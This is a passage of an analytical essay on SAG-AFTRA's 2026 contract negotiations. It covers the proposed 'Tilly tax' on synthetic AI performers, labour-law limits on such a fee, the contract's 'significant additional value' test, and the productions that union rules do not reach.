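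The dockworkers' case tested whether the defence still applies when technology changes the work. Their contract reserved for union members the packing and unpacking of certain containers that would otherwise be handled within 50 miles of a port, and carriers owed $1,000 for each violation. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, found the rules illegal because truckers and warehouse workers now did this packing away from the docks. In 1980 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the Board to consider what work dockworkers had done before containers arrived and whether the rules were meant to preserve it. In 1985 the Court upheld the rules and rejected the Board's argument that a union can't preserve work that technology has eliminated. Shipping regulators later struck down the main rules under a different statute, so an agreement that is legal under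 labour law can still be illegal under another law.

Courts still apply the doctrine. According to USMX, the Supreme Court declined in February 2024 to review a ruling that the ILA's $300 million lawsuit over a new terminal in Charleston sought to preserve its members' work.

Settled law therefore allows a union to bargain to keep traditional work after a new technology arrives, if the employer has the power to assign that work. A studio that casts its own film has this power, and playing human characters is clearly traditional work for actors. SAG-AFTRA would have difficulty when a company buys a finished AI film, because the company never controlled its casting. It would also have difficulty with characters in a film that nobody would have made with actors, because those characters may not replace any work.

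The union's stated motive could also matter. If it defended the fee as a way to preserve parts for actors, its position would be close to the carpenters'. If it presented the fee as a penalty for AI companies that trained models on "stolen performances", those companies could argue that the fee was really aimed at their conduct, not the studios' casting. The fee would be riskier still if producers could avoid it by using an AI supplier with a union contract, because it would look like pressure on suppliers to sign.

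### Where the money can go

The Taft-Hartley Act makes it a crime, with listed exceptions, for an employer to give money to a union that represents its employees. A "Tilly tax" paid straight into SAG-AFTRA's own treasury would therefore be illegal, even if the studios agreed to it.

The most useful exception covers trusts that provide benefits such as medical care and pensions to employees and their families. A written agreement must set out how the employer pays, the union and the employers must have equal numbers of trustees, and an independent accountant must audit the trust every year. If the trustees deadlock, a neutral person decides. The advertising charge already goes to benefit plans, and a film and television fee could be paid the same way with little legal risk. The dockworkers' money also passes through joint trusts. Federal judge Owen described New York's container royalty fund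 as run jointly by labour and management to compensate dockworkers for lost work.

It is less certain how freely a fund could give cash to actors. The exceptions list specific benefits, including pooled holiday and severance pay, but do not mention general compensation for the effects of AI. Dockworkers have received cash for decades, which helps the union's case, but SAG-AFTRA would still have to design its payments to fit the list. The Act also allows employers to pass on dues that workers have authorised in writing. That may explain how the ILA could lawfully receive a tenth of the 2011 royalties, and collecting money this way would be safer for SAG-AFTRA than taking a direct payment from the studios.

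The musicians' independent trust is the alternative. In 1959 shareholders in four record companies asked Judge Gignoux to stop the companies' payments to it, arguing that the trustee, Rosenbaum, really represented the employees. Gignoux refused because the companies had appointed Rosenbaum, the agreement barred any union representative from the post, and Rosenbaum made his own decisions and accounted for the money. A similar fund for actors could support work as well as health care, for example by paying for productions with human casts, but the union would have to give up control of it. Gignoux's trial court decision also doesn't bind other judges, who might rule differently if a trustee simply followed the union's wishes.

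### Payment for work that nobody does

In the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress also restricted "featherbedding", or making employers pay for unnecessary labour. Local 802 AFM's *The silence was deafening* traces this provision to the musicians' strikes. It forbids a union to make an employer pay, "in the nature of an exaction", for services that nobody performs or will perform. At first, a fee equal to an actor's pay for a role that no actor plays seems like the kind of payment Congress meant to ban.

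The Supreme Court has read the Taft-Hartley Act's ban on featherbedding narrowly, as covering only demands for pay without work. In two 1953 decisions, it allowed printers to demand pay for setting duplicate type that newspapers then threw away, and allowed the American Federation of Musicians to demand work for a local orchestra that an Ohio theatre didn't want. The printers had done real work and the musicians were offering to do some, so it didn't matter that the employers had no use for it.

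Neither decision covers a fee charged when no worker is involved. A studio could argue that the money was wages for an imaginary actor, especially if the contract based it on a human's session fees and residuals. The union could answer that it was a contribution to benefits for working actors, agreed as part of their overall pay. The container royalty has had the same structure since 1960. The union probably has the better argument if the money goes to a benefit trust, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban applies to a charge on a machine. A payment to the particular actor who lost the part would be the design most open to legal challenge, because that actor would receive a wage for doing no work.

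## The proposed fee, the studios' refusal and the strike threat

SAG-AFTRA could lawfully ask the studios for a fee on synthetic performers if the money went to a suitable fund, but no public document shows that it formally did so. The union's national board unanimously approved a package of proposals for the talks. Jian's *SAG-AFTRA negotiations begin* (2026) quotes the board's statement that the proposals "are confidential and are not released". The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported on the day the talks opened that the two sides had also agreed to a media blackout. The blackout was still in force that spring, when Crabtree-Ireland told members in SAG-AFTRA's *A Letter From the National Executive Director* (2026) not to rely on news of the bargaining from outside the union.

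### Press accounts of the fee

In late January Variety reported that studios might have to pay a royalty into a union fund when they used a synthetic performer in place of a human. The extract in Slashdot's *Unable To Stop AI, SAG-AFTRA Mulls a Studio Tax On Digital Performers* (2026) describes this as only one of the ideas under discussion. Brendan Bradley, a member of the union's AI task force, said it wasn't a perfect solution but called it "the best bad idea we've got in 2026", according to theGeek.games' *The “Tilly Tax” Is SAG-AFTRA’s Next Move Against AI Actors*. Neither account gives an amount.

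TheWrap expected the union to ask that a production pay whatever it would have paid a member for the role. But it named no source, and it based the expectation on the advertising contract, whose charge it had overstated. Crabtree-Ireland's stated aim of equal cost makes a payment of roughly that size plausible, though he never publicly set out a formula.

Some reports extended the fee to digital replicas. EMARKETER's *SAG-AFTRA’s proposed ‘Tilly tax’ may erase AI talent’s cost advantage* attributes this version to Bloomberg, and The Week's *Actors union and studios seal deal amid growing AI concerns* (2026) likewise says the union wanted human-level pay for "any AI recreation or synthetic performance". Swezey's Bloomberg report, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (2026), says the union wanted to limit both kinds of AI performer but applies the fee only to synthetic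 ones. EMARKETER probably conflated the two points. A fee on replicas would also have had less purpose, since the producer already owes money to the actor being replicated.

Swezey's headline is the strongest public sign that the union proposed the fee. However, the article quotes Crabtree-Ireland only on the general need for economic incentives that favour human work. When the first round of talks ended in mid-March, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, AMPTP Pause Contract Talks With No Deal* still described the fee as something the union "was expected to propose". TheWrap used similar wording after the deal in May. The studios had clearly considered the idea by then, because two of their people told TheWrap why they had rejected it, but they could have rejected it without receiving a written proposal.

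### Why the studios refused

TheWrap's two unnamed studio sources called the fee a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. TheWrap added that studios have long been reluctant to agree to contract terms for technology without an established record of use, and that this reluctance led to the impasse over AI before the 2023 strike.

This argument is weak as an objection to the cost, because a studio that never used a synthetic performer would never pay the fee, but it is a better objection to the size of the fee. With no productions to examine, neither side could know how much a synthetic performer would save or which roles it would take, and a badly chosen fee would have stayed in force for years. The studios could have asked for a right to review the rate, as the dockworkers' container royalty allowed, instead of refusing any fee.

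After the contract was ratified, Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that studios also had a legitimate fear of losing ground to AI companies that have no union contract, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*. He was explaining why the union had not obtained a complete ban, but a fee that cancelled the whole saving from AI would have put studios at much the same disadvantage. However, this fear makes sense only if studios expected synthetic performers to become useful during the contract, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their use was hypothetical.

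The union's case for acting early drew on its experience in 2023. Crabtree-Ireland told the podcast that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had turned AI from a theoretical concern into an immediate crisis within a few months. In an Associated Press interview carried by The Republic, Sean Astin said members had seen the threat at least two years before the 2023 talks. Jian notes that ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in the same month that the 2026 talks began. The video model can create people who resemble no existing actor.

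The union also had a tactical reason not to wait. A strike hurts studios because they can't film without actors. If the union waited to bargain until studios routinely used synthetic performers, it would be asking for a fee when studios could more easily keep working through a strike.

### What a strike would have required

SAG-AFTRA could not strike over the new terms until its contract expired on 30 June. Federal labour law also requires a union that wants to change a contract to give 60 days' notice before striking. Under the union's constitution, 75% of the members who vote must authorise a strike, and the national board then decides whether to call one. In 2023, 98% of those who voted authorised a strike. No such vote appears in news reports on the 2026 talks.

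A strike over a general fee alone would have been legally risky, because the studios may have no duty to bargain over one. Members might also have been reluctant to support it. Kate Bond, a strike captain in 2023 and a member of the union's Los Angeles board, said before the talks that "the No. 1 thing is still residuals", according to theGeek.games. A strike over pay, residuals and AI together would have been legally safer and probably more popular.

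Both sides remembered the damage from the 2023 strike. It lasted 118 days and cost studios billions of dollars, according to an AFP report in The News, *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026). A studio executive told TheWrap that some films and programmes approved before the strike were never made, because the actors were no longer available or the production had lost its location. Agents and lawyers quoted in Cullins's *Warnings as SAG’s 5-Month Strike Clock Starts* (2026) called the 2023 negotiations an "unmitigated catastrophe" and a "total waste of time".

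Many actors had used up their savings during that strike and had found little work since. Jian reports that FilmLA counted 19,694 shoot days in Los Angeles in 2025, 46.5% fewer than in 2022, which implies a 2022 total of about 36,800. The count includes reality television and commercials, so it only roughly measures the work available to film and television actors. An actor without a job loses no wages by striking, but also has less money to live on during a strike. The studios had promised cinemas more films and wanted their streaming services to make a profit. A strike would have hurt both sides enough that the union could credibly threaten one but had good reason to avoid it.

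### The price of a longer contract

The studios' main request was a five-year contract instead of the usual three-year one, which would delay the next talks until 2031 and give them more time without strikes. In return, they planned to offer a record contribution to the unions' health plans. Bleeding Cool cited reports that it would be $110 million. In January, Crabtree-Ireland declined to "respond to a non-proposal" because the union had received no formal offer.

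That money mattered less to the actors than to the writers, whose health plan was close to insolvency. SAG-AFTRA's plan was in better shape, partly because of an unpopular change in 2020. Members could no longer count residuals towards the minimum earnings they needed for health coverage, and many retired actors lost theirs. A lawsuit over the change ended in a $15 million settlement.

A longer contract in effect extends the union's promise not to strike, so Crabtree-Ireland could use the strike threat without repeating it, by withholding the extra time. The day before talks resumed in April, Deadline's *SAG-AFTRA To Resume Talks With AMPTP* reported that he would not accept a longer term unless the studios gave more on AI, though he had privately signalled he was open to four years. The Week went further, claiming that he would refuse any deal without more concessions on AI. Deadline's version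 is more credible because it draws on union sources and fits what Crabtree-Ireland said later. Netflix Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Leaders Defend Four-Year Contract Amid AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him telling The Hollywood Reporter that the AI terms had to leave the union "confident our members would be well cared for during a four-year term".

He also named residuals and pensions as part of the exchange. The studios agreed to pay an extra 1% of performers' earnings into the pension plans, which is worth hundreds of millions of dollars over time, according to the podcast's summary. They also agreed to raise their payments into the streaming compensation fund from 25% to 35% of the actors' residuals for titles that reach the viewing threshold. The union had wanted to lower that threshold, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Because both sides kept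 their proposals secret, outsiders can't tell whether the union gave up a fee on synthetic performers in return for any of these terms.

### From February to June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP open talks |
| 15 March | They pause without a deal so that the studios can bargain with the writers |
| April | The writers agree to a four-year contract and ratify it on the 24th |
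| 27 April | The actors' talks resume |
| 2 May | The two sides reach a tentative agreement |
| 11 May | SAG-AFTRA's national board approves it |
| 14 May to 4 June | Members vote and ratify the contract |

Crabtree-Ireland could not remember any previous contract talks that had started before June. Starting in February gave negotiators time to work through difficult subjects, but any strike was nearly five months away. The first round ran several days longer than planned and ended without an agreement. In the spring letter, he told members there would be time for more bargaining in June if the sides failed to reach a deal in May.

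Meanwhile, the writers' deal weakened the actors' position. The two unions had been on strike together for much of the summer of 2023, but once the writers ratified a contract in April 2026, the actors would have had to strike without them. The writers had also accepted a four-year term, so Deadline expected the actors to do the same. On AI, the writers had won the right to be told when a studio licenses their work for training, but not the right to be paid for it, which was a discouraging precedent for a union seeking a new charge on AI.

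SAG-AFTRA reached its own agreement five days after talks resumed. The Associated Press report *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) describes the negotiations as "drama-free" and says a walkout never seemed likely. Crabtree-Ireland credited the early start and the studios' memory of the 2023 strike. If he was right, that strike contributed more to the deal than his January warning of another.

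The directors' union also agreed to a four-year contract, which its board approved in June, according to the DGA (2026). All three unions will therefore bargain again in 2030, when they could in principle strike together. Until then, SAG-AFTRA can't call a strike against the studios over synthetic performers, even if the technology improves quickly.

### The opposition and the vote

Some members objected to the four-year term for that reason. Others warned that studios would face little constraint in using AI performers and wanted tighter limits, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The national board voted 89% in favour of the contract. The dispute there was about pensions, with a handful of board members opposing the contract's merger of the two plans that the union inherited from its predecessors. Many participants in the Screen Actors Guild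 plan had long suspected that a merger would bail out the other plan. Peter Antico, who had won 35% of the vote for secretary-treasurer in 2025, called the merger a "recipe for disaster".

A third group would have accepted only a ban on AI performers. An article excerpted in FeedBagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* mentions "a contingent of actors" with this view but doesn't name any. Anne-Marie Johnson, one of at least eight dissenters on the 80-member board in 2023, said then that "there should be no AI" and that only human beings should appear in work made for the public, as quoted in RightsTech's *SAG-AFTRA Board Members Explain ‘No’ Votes* (2023). Crabtree-Ireland answered in 2026 that the union could not enforce a ban against AI companies outside its contracts. That is true, but a ban could still have bound any studios that signed it. The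 main obstacle was that the studios would not have agreed to one.

Jian and Wells (2026) made the most detailed public case for a no vote in *Vote NO on the SAG-AFTRA tentative agreement*, written for the World Socialist Web Site, which opposes union leaderships in general. They called the four-year term the deal's most significant concession because it removed the strike threat during the years when AI was likely to replace the most work. They also argued that annual raises of about 3% would barely keep up with living costs. Their statistics need care. In February Jian put the share of members who earn more than $1,000 a year from performing at about 12%, but the May article gives nearly the same share for members who earn more than $26,470.

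Members approved the contract by 91.42% to 8.58%, on a turnout of 19.25%. The 2023 figures come from SAG-AFTRA, and the last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 78.33% | 91.42% |
| Turnout | 38.15% | 19.25% |
| Yes votes as a share of eligible members | 29.9% | 17.6% |
| No votes as a share of eligible members | 8.3% | 1.7% |

Turnout halved between the 2023 and 2026 votes. The share of eligible members who voted yes fell by about two fifths, while the share who voted no fell by four fifths. AI had been the main reason for dissent in 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and someone had circulated a deepfake video in which Crabtree-Ireland appeared to make false statements about the contract. Tens of thousands of people saw it before Instagram took it down.

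The 81% of eligible members who didn't vote may have been satisfied with the contract, resigned to it or no longer working as actors. Ratification needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, so the contract would have failed if about one in five of the non-voters had voted no. Members could only accept or reject the whole package. Someone who wanted a "Tilly tax" as well as the pension money couldn't vote for both, so the result doesn't measure support for the missing fee.

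## The test adopted instead of a fee

Under the studios' 2023 agreement with SAG-AFTRA, a producer who gave a human role to a synthetic performer instead of someone the union's terms would have covered had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The 2026 contract, which members ratified, keeps this duty and also requires the producer to justify the choice.

The 2023 duty was weak. Bargaining covered "appropriate consideration, if any", so the two sides could agree on no payment at all. SAG-AFTRA's published text set no deadline for the notice and no minimum price, and the producer didn't have to give a reason. An arbitrator who found a violation could award only money, and the union would have struggled to prove its loss because proper bargaining might have produced no payment. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) reported that allowing synthetic performers to take roles was a major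 sticking point for members who voted against that contract.

The summary from the Association of Talent Agents shows what the 2026 contract added:

| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and bargaining | Required, with no timetable | Required, on a "strict" schedule |
| Reason for using a synthetic performer | None needed | "Significant additional value" to the film |
| Comparison with a digital replica | None | The producer must show added value over a replica |
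| Human performance | The parties acknowledge its importance | A principle "strongly favoring human performances" |
| Payment to the union's side | Open to bargaining, possibly nothing | Still open to bargaining |
| Remedy | Money, with no stated measure | Damages that may exceed a human's pay |

A fee would have raised money every time a producer used a synthetic performer. Under the test, a producer who proves the character's value still has to bargain over payment, but the summary lists no minimum. The health and pension plans could therefore receive nothing from the synthetic performers that most clearly pass the contract's test.

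### How firm the promise is

Producers agree that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play, unless it brings significant additional value. Screen Global Production quotes the same words from the union's announcement. Taken literally, they describe a state of mind, so a company that had no such plan in 2026 and formed one in 2028 would not have broken its word. A studio's lawyer could also argue that the parties deliberately chose softer language for synthetic performers, since the summary uses "may not" for other AI rules, including a ban on using an actor's fingerprints for purposes unrelated to the film.

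The rest of the passage supports reading the statement as a promise. The summary lists it among the "additional protections" to which producers commit, and says they "must demonstrate" the value. The union can also go to arbitration if a producer should "violate any of the foregoing". A producer can't violate a description of its own plans, so the arbitration clause makes sense only if the statement is a promise. Arbitrators usually prefer a reading that gives every clause some effect, so the union probably has the better argument. But they would apply the memorandum of agreement, not the summary, and its exact wording could strengthen or weaken that argument.

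An arbitrator might also take a middle position, that a producer complies if it honestly and reasonably expects the character to add value. If a studio cast a synthetic villain that the director thought would improve the film, but critics found the result lifeless, the studio would win if the arbitrator judged its expectations at the time of casting. It could lose if the arbitrator judged the finished film.

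The other two commitments are harder to enforce on their own. Producers accept the principle favouring human performances, and agree that humans "will continue to perform services" under the contracts. A single synthetic character in a film full of actors would hardly breach either. They are probably most useful in a close case, where the union can cite them as evidence that the parties wanted doubts resolved in the actor's favour.

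### Whether saving money counts as value

People involved in the talks told TheWrap that the two sides did not agree on a definition of "significant additional value". The most important unsettled question is whether saving money counts.

The union has a good argument that savings don't count, because the value has to go "to the motion picture" and money the studio keeps adds nothing to the picture. If any saving were enough, the test would also exclude very little, since producers would seldom use a synthetic performer that cost more than an actor.

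A studio could reply that the summary of the film contract contains nothing like the Commercials Contract's express ban on economic motives. It could also argue that viewers benefit when it generates a minor character and spends the savings on a better battle scene. An arbitrator who accepted this argument would have to accept it from almost everyone, because any producer can point to something on screen that the savings paid for. An arbitrator would therefore more likely ask what the character itself contributes. That question doesn't settle the case of a film that nobody could afford to make with actors, where the savings determine whether the film gets made.

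The word "significant" suggests that a small improvement isn't enough, but improvements in art are hard to measure. A director might testify that a generated face had the strangeness the part needed, and the union could call another director to disagree. An arbitrator whose usual cases concern overtime and dismissals may be reluctant to overrule the person who made the film, which would favour producers.

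### What each side has to prove

The producer has to prove the value. This is a gain for the union over the advertising contract, which does not assign the burden of proof. But the union would probably first have to show that the test applies, because in labour arbitration the side that alleges a violation normally has to prove it. The union would need to show that the character meets the definition of a synthetic performer, that the role is human, and that a human would otherwise have played it. A producer that has not disclosed its original casting plans could contest the last point.

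The producer must also compare the synthetic performer with a digital replica, which the contract may treat as human performance for this purpose. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that this "narrows the use of synthetics in a very significant way", because a replica can usually produce the same scene.

Accounts differ on whether the producer has to consider only a replica that already exists. The trade site RedShark News, citing Variety, says the comparison is with the actor's "existing digital avatar". Most actors don't have one, so the producer could often say there was nothing to compare. The agents' summary refers more broadly to "what can be done with a Digital Replica", which would include one the producer could make. The broader version is more likely to be right, because it comes from a summary of the contract's terms, while the other comes from a news report about another news report.

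### Four roles under the test

Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that producers cite danger and physical impossibility when they explain why they want a synthetic performer. He said the union would ask why a replica of one of its members couldn't do the stunt instead. If a script calls for a courier to fall from a bridge onto the deck of a ship, which no stunt performer could do, the producer can still hire an actor for the earlier scenes and build a replica from that footage, without a separate scan. A synthetic courier would therefore probably fail the test. The producer would have a better case if it had offered the part to several actors and all of them had refused to let a replica die that way.

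The producer has a stronger argument when the character is itself artificial, even if the contract covers the role. A film about an AI being could gain something from a lead that really is computer-generated. A replica of an actor could speak the same lines, but viewers would know it was based on a real person. The difficulty for the union is that a writer can turn almost any character into an android. If a detective is human in early drafts of the script and becomes a machine in the week the producer prices the cast, those drafts would be the union's best evidence that the change was an excuse, and an arbitrator could agree.

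A producer who generates a crowd scene just to save money should fail the test. Forty extras for three days cost $27,720 at the minimum of $231 a day that SAGindie lists, or about $33,700 with benefit contributions. Apart from that saving, generated figures add nothing to the film that the extras wouldn't. Comparing them with replicas doesn't help the producer, who can't replace covered extras with replicas either. But the test might not apply at all, because it is unclear whether the rules on synthetic performers cover extras. The union might also think the sums too small to justify bringing a case.

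The hardest case is a synthetic lead that a studio casts for publicity. Studios pay human stars largely for the audience they bring, so it would be strange to say that fame has no value to a film. A studio could point to months of free press coverage. The union could answer with YouGov's finding that AI-generated characters put off far more Americans than they attract. It could also argue that a replica of a consenting star would attract attention too. Neither side would have box-office figures before the film opens. The novelty should also wear off, so the first studio to try this would have a stronger case than later ones.

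### A known fee against an uncertain penalty

With a fixed fee, a producer can put the cost of a synthetic performer into the budget and decide. Under the test, it has to estimate the chance of losing an arbitration, the damages an arbitrator would award, and the cost of waiting. Crabtree-Ireland expected bargaining, and possibly arbitration, to take roughly a month. The expected cost is then:

chance of losing × damages + cost of the delay

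The table applies this to two roles. Every figure except the day performer's pay is hypothetical. The table assumes that an arbitrator would award twice what the human would have earned, and it leaves out legal fees.

| Hypothetical case | Human's pay | Chance of losing | Damages | Cost of delay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day performer, early notice | $1,283 | 25% | $2,566 | None | $642 |
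| Day performer, late notice | $1,283 | 25% | $2,566 | $20,000 | $20,642 |
| Lead, weak case for the union | $1,000,000 | 25% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Lead, strong case for the union | $1,000,000 | 60% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,300,000 |

For day performers, the deterrent depends almost entirely on the delay. A producer who has already booked a stage and crew could lose far more in a month than the actor would have cost, so it would make little sense to wait for permission to use a synthetic performer as a waiter. A producer who notifies the union six months before filming loses no time and has an expected cost of half the actor's pay. The deterrent is therefore strongest against producers who decide late. Studios that planned to use synthetic performers routinely could build the month into their schedules.

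For the lead, the chance of losing matters more. The expected cost equals the human's pay when that chance is 45%. The chance would have to be 90% if the arbitrator awarded only the human's pay, or 18% if the award were five times the pay. Under the contract, damages "will not necessarily be limited" to a human's compensation, which permits a larger award but doesn't require one. Labour arbitrators usually try to compensate for a loss and seldom punish. The union could still ask for benefit contributions and residuals on top of the pay, and might argue for a share of what the producer saved.

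Pay is also the wrong benchmark for a producer who generates the whole scene. In the earlier example of a one-day part on location, generating everything saved $12,840. With a 25% chance of losing and no delay, the expected penalty would cancel that saving only if damages reached $51,360, about 40 times the actor's daily pay.

### When the arbitrator rules

These sums assume that the producer uses the synthetic performer before an arbitrator rules. TheWrap describes arbitration as the next step when bargaining fails, and Crabtree-Ireland's estimate of a month seems to include it, so the ruling would come before filming. A producer who lost then could hire an actor. The producer would have spent some time and legal fees but would owe no damages, because the synthetic performer would not have been used. The actor would get the part, which is what the union wants most.

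In the agents' summary, arbitration instead depends on a violation, and failing to agree isn't itself a violation. A producer could therefore bargain in good faith, reach no agreement, film the synthetic character and defend its value later. The union could then seek money for the role already filled, but it probably couldn't have the character removed from the film or delay the release, because the 2023 contract limited remedies to money and the 2026 summary mentions only damages.

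### Whether uncertainty deters

Crabtree-Ireland presents the vagueness as an advantage. A company that uses a synthetic performer is taking a risk, he told TheWrap, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". According to RedShark News, union leaders argued that the test and the arbitration clause together would confine synthetic performers to a few edge cases.

He is probably right about cautious producers. A small company with one film in production can't spread its losses across many projects, and a single award of $2 million could bankrupt it. Its lenders might refuse to finance a film with an unresolved claim. For such a company, a 25% chance of paying $2 million is worse than a certain bill for $500,000, even though the expected cost is the same.

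A large studio can absorb one bad award, and it has more reason to fight than a small producer because a victory would help with all its later films. One arbitrator's decision doesn't usually bind the next, but lawyers cite past awards and both sides adjust their offers to them. A studio could wait for a film in which a synthetic character plainly worked, take that case to arbitration, and win an interpretation of "value" that favors studios. Under a fixed fee, it could have disputed only whether the fee applied. This objection is serious because the studios that can best bear the uncertainty also employ the most actors.

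SAG-AFTRA can also choose which cases to bring. The case of the generated crowd or the synthetic courier would be a good first choice, and a large award would make the risk look much worse to every producer.

Many disputes may never reach an arbitrator. In the third row of the table, the studio's expected loss and the union's expected gain from damages are both $500,000. Both sides would save legal costs by settling for about that sum during the bargaining the contract requires. The test would then work like a privately negotiated fee, in this case half the human's pay. The union could refuse such offers if it cared more about the role than the money, but it would be giving up a certain payment to pursue a claim it would probably lose.

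### What the contract does to the price of a replica

The 2026 contract also makes some replicas more expensive. For an independently created replica, such as one the actor already owns, the new minimum at the day performer rate is $1,565, including 22% contributions but not residuals. Under the 2023 terms, the producer also owed contributions but could negotiate the fee down to very little.

The change protects actors with little bargaining power, since famous ones already charged far more. It also widens the cost gap between a replica and a synthetic performer, for which there is no minimum. A producer who could once have paid an unknown actor $200 to use a replica now has a stronger financial reason to use a synthetic performer instead. The value test is supposed to prevent that switch, but if arbitrators apply it loosely, some producers could still switch.

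The new minimum may still be much less than a human's pay. The summary describes the day rate as the minimum "for use" of the replica, without multiplying it by the days an actor would have worked. Producers do have to count those days for a replica made from an actor employed on the film. If the memorandum requires only one day's pay for an independently created replica, a part that would take an actor four days could cost $1,283 instead of $5,132, before contributions and residuals.

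Producers must also keep replicas secure and have an "articulable business reason" when they ask to scan an actor. They remain responsible for a replica they sell unless the union approves the buyer. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, they will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica. These rules exist because a replica copies a real person's face and voice, and they make a synthetic performer simpler to own than a replica.

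Strikes widen the difference. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a ban on replacing a performer with a replica during a strike. The agents' summary describes a narrower ban, which applies only where the use needs the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. A producer could therefore still use a replica for changes that keep a scene substantially as scripted. The summary lists no such rule for synthetic performers, so a studio preparing for a strike might value a synthetic character because no actor can withdraw it. The union would surely object that this adds value to the studio's bargaining position and not to the film. But it might be unable to take that objection to arbitration, because a strike over the next contract would come after this one expires in June 2030, and an employer's duty to arbitrate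 new disputes generally ends with the contract.

### How lawyers have read the clause

Two law firms commenting on the deal treat the clause more as a procedure than a prohibition. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes the 2026 memorandum as creating a "bargaining process" for producers who want a synthetic performer in a human role. The firm, which advises employers, tells them that planning for AI now involves contract compliance as well as technical questions. It doesn't suggest that studios have given up the option of using synthetic performers.

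Ivy Kagen Bierman, who chairs the entertainment practice at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the clause allows discussion "in real time on real projects" and prepares for more concrete terms in the next contract. This is a reasonable defence of leaving "value" undefined in 2026, when the studios had no synthetic productions to base a definition on. But it depends on the two sides learning from actual cases, and the rest of the industry would learn very little from confidential settlements.

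### The animation contracts

On 29 October 2026 the union announced that members had ratified new contracts for television animation and basic cable animation, with 94.5% in favour. The terms apply retroactively from 1 July and run until 30 June 2030, the same day the film and television contract ends (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reported that the television animation agreement includes the AI improvements from the live-action contracts and keeps the provisions written for animation.

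Those two sets of rules are hard to combine because they cover different roles. The live-action value test protects only human roles, while the earlier animation agreement's duty to bargain over synthetic voices also covers nonhuman characters, such as a talking dog. If the value test applied as widely as the animation rule, a producer would have to show what an AI voice adds to the dog, compared with an actor or a replica of the actor's voice. That would be difficult, because actors already voice nonhuman characters, and arguments about danger or physical impossibility don't apply in a recording booth. If the test stays limited to human roles, it would not cover many cartoon parts, and the union would have only the older right to bargain over them.

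### The first five months

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a producer giving notice under the film and television clause, using a synthetic performer that the clause would cover, or going to arbitration over one. The contract had been in force for only five months. Producers also send their notices to the union, not the press, and under the 2023 terms the union's regular meetings with each producer about AI were subject to confidentiality agreements. The lack of public cases could mean that the test had deterred studios, that they did not yet want to use synthetic performers, or that a producer and the union had settled a case privately.

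## Productions the union's rules do not reach

A producer that has signed no SAG-AFTRA contract can use a synthetic performer without notifying the union, paying its benefit plans or showing that the character adds anything. No public count shows how much AI-performed work is made this way. XR's survey on synthetic talent in advertising doesn't separate non-union work from union work, and no comparable figure exists for film and television.

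The union's main leverage over these producers is Global Rule One, which forbids members to work for a company that hasn't signed a union contract. A producer who wants well-known actors therefore has to sign. The rule has less effect on productions that need fewer actors, and no effect on those that don't need any.

### Advertisements and vertical dramas

An advertiser that wants a famous actor to appear beside a synthetic character will usually need a union contract, but a furniture shop that only wants a generated customer to sit on a sofa will not. If the shop streams the advertisement for a year, it avoids the $3,934 that a signatory would owe. An advertiser that has already signed can't avoid the charge by calling a commercial non-union, but the charge gives other advertisers another reason not to sign. Public pressure might still deter a national brand that fears bad publicity, though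 it is unlikely to affect the shop.

Actors who work on non-union advertisements have only the protection they negotiate for themselves. Crabtree-Ireland warned them on America's Work Force Union Podcast to be careful about the AI rights they sign away, because companies were moving quickly to write such rights into their contracts. If an actor accepts a broad clause for one day's pay, the advertiser could generate several more commercials from the footage.

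Vertical dramas are serials made for phones, with episodes that usually last a minute or two. The 2026 film and television contract mentions them but sets no special terms. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the union may ask to meet the AMPTP if an AMPTP member company starts making them on "more than an experimental basis". If they can't agree on terms, the union may publish recommendations for people negotiating their own deals. Such advice might help an actor, but it can't affect a synthetic performer because nobody negotiates for one.

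Until then, a vertical drama made by an AMPTP company falls under the contract's new media terms, which leave pay open to negotiation and omit some of the usual conditions. Negotiable pay would also complicate any attempt at cost parity, because if a human actor might have accepted $150 for the day, a matching fee for an AI performer would be only $150. Many verticals come from specialist app companies outside the AMPTP, and even the promise of a meeting doesn't apply to them.

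### Work made abroad

Global Rule One applies to SAG-AFTRA members working in other countries, so a Korean or British producer has to deal with the union to cast one of them, but not to make a production with only local actors or no actors.

A less obvious gap arises when a signatory studio films abroad. If the studio films in London and uses AI to generate a shopkeeper whom a local actor would have played under a British agreement, it could argue that it needn't notify SAG-AFTRA because the synthetic performer hasn't replaced anyone the union covers. Any protection for that actor's job would then depend on the British union, Equity.

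Equity has focused more on actors' data. In October 2025 it backed a Scottish actor who believed that Tilly Norwood's makers had used her image, which Particle6 denied. It also threatened to organise mass requests under data protection law to make companies reveal whether they had used members' data in AI content. In a non-binding ballot that December, 99% of the film and television members who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure adequate AI protections.

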